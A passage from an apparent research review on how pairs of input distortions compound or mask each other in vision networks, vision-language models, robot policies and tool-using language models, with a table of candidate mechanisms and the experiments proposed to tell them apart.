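Blur removes fine detail, so there may be little left for a second distortion to damage. *Disentangling Image Distortions in Deep Feature Space* (2020) examined the features that the ResNet-50 network extracts from images with two distortions. When images had both blur and noise, the features indicated the amount of blur more reliably than the amount of noise. Blur also partly masked JPEG compression. This shows that blur can hide traces of another distortion in a network's features, although the hidden distortion might still cause errors.

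A small trial by Cheng and colleagues hints that similar distortions can compound more than different ones, the opposite of what we would expect if masking were the general rule. Elastic stretching, glass blur and pixelation all disrupt fine detail, yet together they did 1.45 times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects. Colour shift and snow combined with either glass blur or elastic stretching did 0.93 times as much harm as the sum. The evidence is weak, partly because there may have been less accuracy left to lose under the harsher combinations.

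A second distortion can also partly undo the first, as when blur smooths away noise, and this could turn a failure into a success. But some apparent improvements are probably due to chance. Sui and colleagues found that as corruption became more severe, vision-language models' support for the correct answer fell on questions they had originally got right and rose slightly on those they had got wrong. They interpret the gains as a sign of instability because the same corruption did more damage elsewhere.

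### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms make different predictions, and most of the experiments need only small additions to the four-condition test.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Used-up margin | Changes in margin add, and milder severities compound less | Measure margins in all four conditions at several severities |
| Lost redundancy | Distortions of different cues compound more than equally harmful distortions of the same cue | Compare pairs matched for their separate harm |
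| Order | Swapping the distortions changes the score | Run both orders at the same strengths |
| Missing training | Practice on combinations reduces compounding at the same single-factor scores | Train on half of the pairs and test on the rest |
| Errors between stages | Correcting an early stage removes most of the extra failures | Replace that stage's output with the right one |

The severity prediction is a weak test by itself, because almost any interaction should shrink as the distortions become milder. Checking whether the margins add is more informative. Robot policies have no convenient margin to measure, but a tester could run each case many times in each condition and estimate the chance of success.

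A tester could check whether distortions compound by using up a shared margin or by removing redundancy between cameras. The test would use four distortions that each lower a robot's success rate from 95% to 80%, two affecting only the outside camera and two affecting only the wrist camera. If each distortion uses up a similar amount of a shared margin, two on the same camera should do about as much harm as one on each camera. If redundancy matters, one on each camera should do more harm.

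Training on combinations usually also improves single-factor scores, and distortions of the same severity compound less in a system with larger margins. To control for this, the tester can strengthen each distortion until the single-factor scores return to their old levels, then test the pairs again. Any remaining improvement is specific to combinations. If it extends to pairs absent from training, the system has learned corrections it can combine. Otherwise, the system has probably memorised particular pairs.

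*ToolRobustBench* includes a small example of the stage experiment, again with one kind of perturbation at a time. When tools had unfamiliar names, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 21 of 30 tasks, and adding readable names next to them raised this to all 30. When requests were confusing, most errors began with the choice of tool, and telling the model to reason carefully about the arguments left its score unchanged at 21 of 30. Testing the same kind of repair on paired perturbations would show whether early errors cause the extra failures.

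Comparing existing systems is a poor substitute for these experiments because the systems differ in architecture, training data and method at once. A difference in how they handle combinations therefore can't be attributed to any one of these, as Sawada and Kasahara warn about their own six policies.
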